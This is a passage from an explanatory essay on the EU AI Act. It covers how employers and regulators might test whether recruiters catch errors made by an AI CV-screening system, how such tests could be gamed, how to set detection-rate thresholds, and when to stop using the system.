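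Once the rules apply, a market surveillance authority can ask the screening company for its technical documentation, including its assessment of the oversight measures. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after sale, including data from deployers. If the company relies on recruiters to catch a known error, the authority can reasonably ask how the company knows they catch it.

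The regulator can also ask the employer for its logs and for proof of the recruiter's training and authority. But an employer that hasn't run a seeded-error test has not automatically broken the law. The regulator would have to show from the caseload, timestamps or other evidence that the recruiter lacked the necessary competence, training, authority or support. The threat of a fine could still persuade employers to run a test, because a good result would help them rebut such a case. An organisation that gives a regulator misleading figures risks a separate fine.

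Official guidance could make the duty clearer. In a May law blog post, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) noted that the Commission's draft guidelines covered only the classification of systems and that guidance on compliance duties would follow. As of early December, the Commission does not appear to have published that guidance.

The European Commission has, however, drafted the form for impact assessments under Article 27. In a notice of 16 November 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, it invites comments until 15 January 2027 and asks deployers to try out the draft.

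The easiest reform may be to add a question to this form: "Have you tested how many of the system's errors your overseers catch, and what was the result?" The form follows the list in Article 27, which requires a description of oversight measures, so the Commission could probably ask about tests but not make them compulsory. The market surveillance authority receives the results, so it could at least use the "no" answers to decide which deployers to examine.

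The answer could also come from an earlier assessment, including the provider's. Article 27 lets deployers rely on these in similar cases, although they must update outdated information. The furniture manufacturer would not have to fill in the form at all. The European Commission also plans an online tool to help deployers complete the form, so vendors of software for this purpose will compete with an official product.

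Regulators would need new law to set a binding minimum detection rate, to require a trial of every high-risk system before sale, or to explicitly require all employers to test their overseers and report the results. Harmonised standards could lead many providers to run something close to a pre-sale trial without new law, but providers may choose another way to comply.

### Small firms, gamed tests and missing thresholds

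A test with 60 planted errors and 200 correct recommendations takes a recruiter eight hours and 40 minutes at two minutes per case. That would add little work for an employer with 10,000 applications. For an employer with 300, the test would take almost as long as the review itself, not counting the time needed to write the test cases.

Small employers could instead run a shorter test with cases from the provider. Ten planted errors are too few to measure a detection rate, but enough to expose a recruiter who approves everything. A recruiter who catches 80% of errors on average would catch three or fewer of the ten in less than one test in 1,000. Most AI systems would need no test, since the Commission estimates that only 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk (cited in Laux and Ruschemeier).

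People can also learn to pass a test without getting better at oversight. If every employer needed a detection rate of 80%, vendors would soon sell courses on how to pass, and recruiters might learn to recognise the planted CVs. Laux and Ruschemeier compare a standard test for automation bias with the Implicit Association Test for unconscious bias. Psychologists still dispute how well the Implicit Association Test predicts behaviour, and a test for automation bias might have the same weakness.

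Regulators could make a test with planted errors harder to cheat on by changing the cases, keeping some of them secret and having an outsider reread real decisions. If recruiters catch 90% of the planted errors but the outsider finds that they missed half of the real ones, the employer cannot rely on the test score. A target for the override rate would be much easier to game, because recruiters could meet it by rejecting recommendations at random.

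There is no agreed minimum detection rate, and setting one figure for every system would be a mistake because the rate needed depends on how often the system errs. An employer could start from the number of wrong rejections it is prepared to leave uncorrected, such as ten in every 1,000 recommendations. If the system makes 30 wrong rejections per 1,000, recruiters would have to catch 20 of them, or 67%. If it makes 60, they would have to catch 50, or 83%.

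This calculation depends on the figure of ten, and an employer that wants to save money will choose a generous number. Before setting a limit, regulators could require employers to disclose and justify their number. Regulators would then learn what employers consider acceptable and what recruiters can achieve. Meanwhile, they could object to oversight that leaves more harm than no oversight.

Results do not transfer between workplaces, so no provider or vendor could honestly promise a detection rate that holds for every customer. Green cites research showing that American judges changed how they used algorithms over time, and that practitioners' responses depend on local arrangements. Green therefore wants monitoring to continue after adoption. A short test at each employer could show whether its own recruiters do as well as those in the screening company's trial.

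### When the test shows that oversight fails

Walter argues that nobody should rely on human oversight where tests show it does not prevent harm, and that the Act should limit or prohibit it in those cases. A contributor to The Parliament Magazine goes further, arguing that nobody should use a system in its current form if oversight cannot prevent its biases.

The stricter conclusion fits EU law better. An employer that removed an ineffective recruiter and kept the screening system would still need an overseer under Article 26, and it would be making the fully automated decisions that the GDPR restricts. The employer would have to improve the oversight, make the system safer or stop using it.

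Walter cites Green as a researcher who would abandon human oversight altogether, but Green explicitly rejects that. Green would decide case by case, according to how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
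| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm mostly decides | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

Choosing whom to interview requires considerable discretion. If the screening system often misreads careers abroad, recruiters under Green's scheme would read the CVs without it, at least until the provider fixes it.

Fixing the system may well be easier than training every customer's recruiters to compensate for its flaws. The EDPS warns against using human oversight to excuse a defective system, citing IBM's Watson for Oncology, which sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its makers assumed that doctors would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge its recommendations. The screening company could change its system to recognise foreign employers. It could also limit the system to recommending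 whom to invite, so that a recruiter reads every other CV without seeing a score.

Recruiters also make mistakes without AI, so stopping use of the system is not necessarily safer. A fair test would include a group that works without the system, as the Joint Research Centre's experiment did. If that group turned away more good applicants than people overseeing the system did, going back to manual screening would harm applicants. Green replies in part that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still improve its decisions in other ways.

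A good test result does not show that a system should exist. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition and predictive policing, however well people oversee them. Green also fears that better oversight would make such systems harder to oppose.

Before the first test of the screening system, the employer should set the conditions under which it will stop using the system, because by the time a bad result arrives, it may have 300 applicants waiting and a manager who wants the vacancy filled by Monday.
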